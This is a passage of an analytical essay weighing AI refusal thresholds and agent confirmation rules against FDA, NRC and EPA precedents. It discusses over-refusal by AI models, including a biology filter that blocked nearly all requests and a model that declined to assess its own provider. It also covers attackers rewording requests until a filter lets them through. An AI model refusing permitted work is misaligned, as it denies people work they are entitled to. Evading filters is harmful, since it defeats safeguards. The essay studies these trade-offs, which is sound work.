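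The FDA took a similar middle course when it approved L-dopa early and relied on doctors to watch for harm. An agent also has intermediate options, such as drafting a payment without sending it.

### Asking when a mistake would be hard to undo

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old project files, and there is a 1% chance that the user still needs one of them. Asking first costs the user a minute, so B in the threshold formula is 1. If there is no backup, a wrong deletion loses two weeks' work, or 4,800 minutes. The agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above

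1 / (1 + 4,800), or about 0.02%.

If there is a backup that takes half an hour to restore, the threshold is

1 / (1 + 30), or about 3.2%.

When the chance of a mistake is 1%, the agent should ask if there is no backup and go ahead if there is one. The average time lost by going ahead is 48 minutes without a backup and 18 seconds with one.

If one backup in 20 is unusable, the average loss from a wrong deletion rises to about 269 minutes (0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 4,800), and the threshold falls to about 0.4%. The agent should then go back to asking before it deletes. But if it can test the backup in a few seconds without bothering the user, it should do that first and ask only if the test fails. A developer who wants an agent to ask fewer questions can therefore give it reliable ways to undo its work, which reduces the harm from mistakes even if the agent makes just as many.

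The calculation assumes that the user reads the question. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo should also make this more likely, by reducing approval fatigue.

The argument for this remedy is strong, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Current agents don't seem to follow it, since the models in AgentAbstain stopped about as often when a user wanted information as when the user wanted a change. The Microsoft safety check covers whether an action can be undone, but Agarwal and colleagues tested the check as a whole, so their results don't show how much that part contributes.

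An action that is reversible in principle can take a long time to reverse. The FDA had the power to withdraw Makena after its confirmatory trial failed, but the drug stayed on sale for about four more years. Similarly, if nobody can restore a backup until next week, an agent should count a week's disruption as part of H.

### Looser limits for people the developer has checked

A developer can also set different limits for different users. In the earlier example, a harmful answer counts as a loss of 100,000 and a needless refusal as a loss of 10, so the filter should refuse when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 5,000 anonymous people who ask a question about a virus would misuse the answer, but only 1 in 100,000 vetted researchers would, the filter should refuse the anonymous people and answer the researchers. A needless refusal is also a bigger loss for a researcher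 than for a curious reader. If that loss is 100, the threshold for researchers rises to about 1 in 1,000.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks the identity of people who defend computer systems and relaxes safeguards for them. OpenAI later added tiers and gave customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less security work. With GPT-5.5, it also made its classifiers trigger fewer refusals for approved defenders. Anthropic started with a smaller group. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview model when OpenAI expanded its own programme in April.

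Anthropic has since widened access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply through separate verification programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser limits on biology. Anthropic had begun blocking nearly all biology on Fable 5 in June, and when it released Fable 5.1 in September, it still only expected to open enrolment for scientists soon, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Most professional biologists therefore had no access to Anthropic's best models for their own work for nearly three months.

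Verification also has drawbacks. For its life-science programme, OpenAI accepts select institutions with existing service agreements and considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, but a scientist working alone or at a small company may be unable to join such a programme. Anthropic also requires customers of its Mythos models, by default, to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which some laboratories may not be able to accept.

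Credentials don't prove good intentions. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) summarises five cases in which Anthropic says researchers tried to use its models for potentially dangerous biology. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. A programme that checked only whether applicants were real scientists might have admitted that user. Legitimate research can look the same, so some of the people Anthropic blocked may have meant no harm.

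The closest older case to verified access is the expanded-access programme for the AIDS drug didanosine. Without lowering its standard for everyone, the FDA was able to help the people who lost most by waiting. To judge whether verified access works as well, outsiders would need to know how many honest applicants a developer rejects and how many of the users it admits misuse the model.

### Margins with a reason, a cost and a review date

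Some harmless requests will stay blocked however well a developer trains and verifies. A safety margin is easier to defend if the developer explains why it exists, measures what it blocks and sets a date to reconsider it. Anthropic gave its reason for Fable 5's biology filter and the percentage by which the August update cut fallbacks. But it didn't give the share of harmless biology requests that the new filter still blocks, and it promised further improvements without setting a date.

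A percentage cut in false positives means little without the original rate. Anthropic says that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because they now let users search for software flaws. If the old filter blocked 5% of harmless programming requests, the new one blocks 2%, which would still interrupt many programmers every day. If the old one blocked 0.1%, hardly anyone would notice the remaining 0.04%.

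Setting a date helps, as FDA officials decided sooner once they had review deadlines to meet. A developer could similarly commit to reviewing a margin after 60 days and publishing how many harmless requests it had blocked and how many harmful ones it had caught. After the review, the developer should be free to keep the margin or even widen it. Some FDA approvals made just before a deadline may have been rushed, and a developer that promised to loosen a filter by a fixed date could make the same mistake.

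Publishing a value for avoided harm isn't enough if nobody uses it. The NRC had a dollar value for avoided radiation for decades, but by its own account nuclear plants often spent far more than that to avoid it. Someone has to compare the safety margin's drawbacks with its benefits and have the authority to narrow it.

### What developers have to fear

An AI model has no licence to lose and can't be sued, so it lacks a doctor's reasons for self-protective caution. Its developer does have such reasons, because a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit, an investigation or a damaging headline, while most people who get a needless refusal just try something else. The developer can build its own caution into the model through training. If concern for its reputation leads the developer to score harmful answers as ten times worse than users would, the model's threshold for refusing falls about tenfold,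 like that of the official who ignored nine tenths of the benefit.

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, says that companies build concerns about legal liability and their brand into their training rewards. His own evidence is thin, since it comes from one 86-turn conversation in which a model readily analysed other companies but repeatedly declined to evaluate its own provider. Lee doesn't claim to know why, and accepts that safety concerns or a side effect of training could explain it.

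Commercial pressure can also reduce caution, because customers may leave a developer whose model refuses too much or whose agents keep stopping. Developers' self-interest could therefore make a chatbot too cautious about topics that attract reporters and an agent too ready to delete files.

To apply the military hospital comparison to AI, a researcher could measure how often the same model refuses the same requests before and after a change in its developer's legal exposure. If a new law shielded developers from lawsuits over medical answers but not over legal ones, and the model then refused fewer medical questions but just as many legal ones, the medical refusals that stopped would probably have been meant to protect the developer.

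### Where the professions are a poor guide

Several differences between AI systems and the professions justify wider margins for some requests. One is that an attacker can keep rewording a request to get past an AI system, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance to fool a radiologist. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of getting through. Error rates for ordinary users therefore understate the value of a margin that makes attackers search longer for a gap.

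That argument weakens when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Leong reports that after Claude refused the user from the military institute, the user turned to VPNs to reach less restricted models. Claude's refusal prevented little harm if those models could have done the work, but it may have prevented a great deal if they couldn't. So a wide margin makes most sense for abilities that only the newest models have, and a developer should narrow it as those abilities become common.

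The risk of catastrophe also favours caution, because a pandemic could kill far more people than any drug the FDA has approved. If a harmful answer would do a million times as much damage as a refusal, the agent should refuse when the chance of harm is above about one in a million. But nobody can estimate the chance of misuse that precisely, and a developer that makes a cautious guess at every step will overstate it, as the EPA's scientists did with cancer risk. A huge possible loss also can't justify blocking textbook questions once a filter can recognise them.

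Errors shared by every copy of a model can be a reason for more caution or for less. Suppose a million agents each do one job a day and average one mistake per 10,000 jobs. If the mistakes are independent, there are about 100 a day, which a support team could repair. If they all come from a flaw that appears on one day in 10,000, there are no mistakes on most days and a million on the day it appears. The average is the same, but the second pattern could be far more harmful if the agents are moving money or running power networks. That risk justifies a wider safety margin for such actions, and perhaps a limit on how many copies can take them at once.

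Needless refusals spread in the same way, as they did with Fable 5's biology filter. This is a reason to use narrower margins on ordinary work, or at least to test a filter on some of the people it will affect before releasing it to all of them.

Developers can also adjust an agent's caution more easily than the older institutions could adjust theirs. A utility can't easily remove concrete it has already poured, and it took 30 years and an epidemic to speed up American drug approval, but Anthropic loosened its biology filter in two months. A wide safety margin at launch does less damage if it lasts only weeks, so the ability to adjust quickly can justify starting with one when an agent has a new and dangerous ability. When users can undo an agent's mistakes, it supports starting with a narrow margin and widening it if problems appear. Both policies depend on the developer actually making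 the change.

The strongest reason to narrow margins in the long run is that developers can count refusals. Nobody kept a list of the Americans who died waiting for a drug, but a developer can log each blocked request and have independent experts examine a sample. The experts could look for whole categories of requests, such as textbook questions, where the chance of harm is far below the threshold. The logs won't include requests that people never made because they gave up after a few refusals, so a developer would need to survey those users too.
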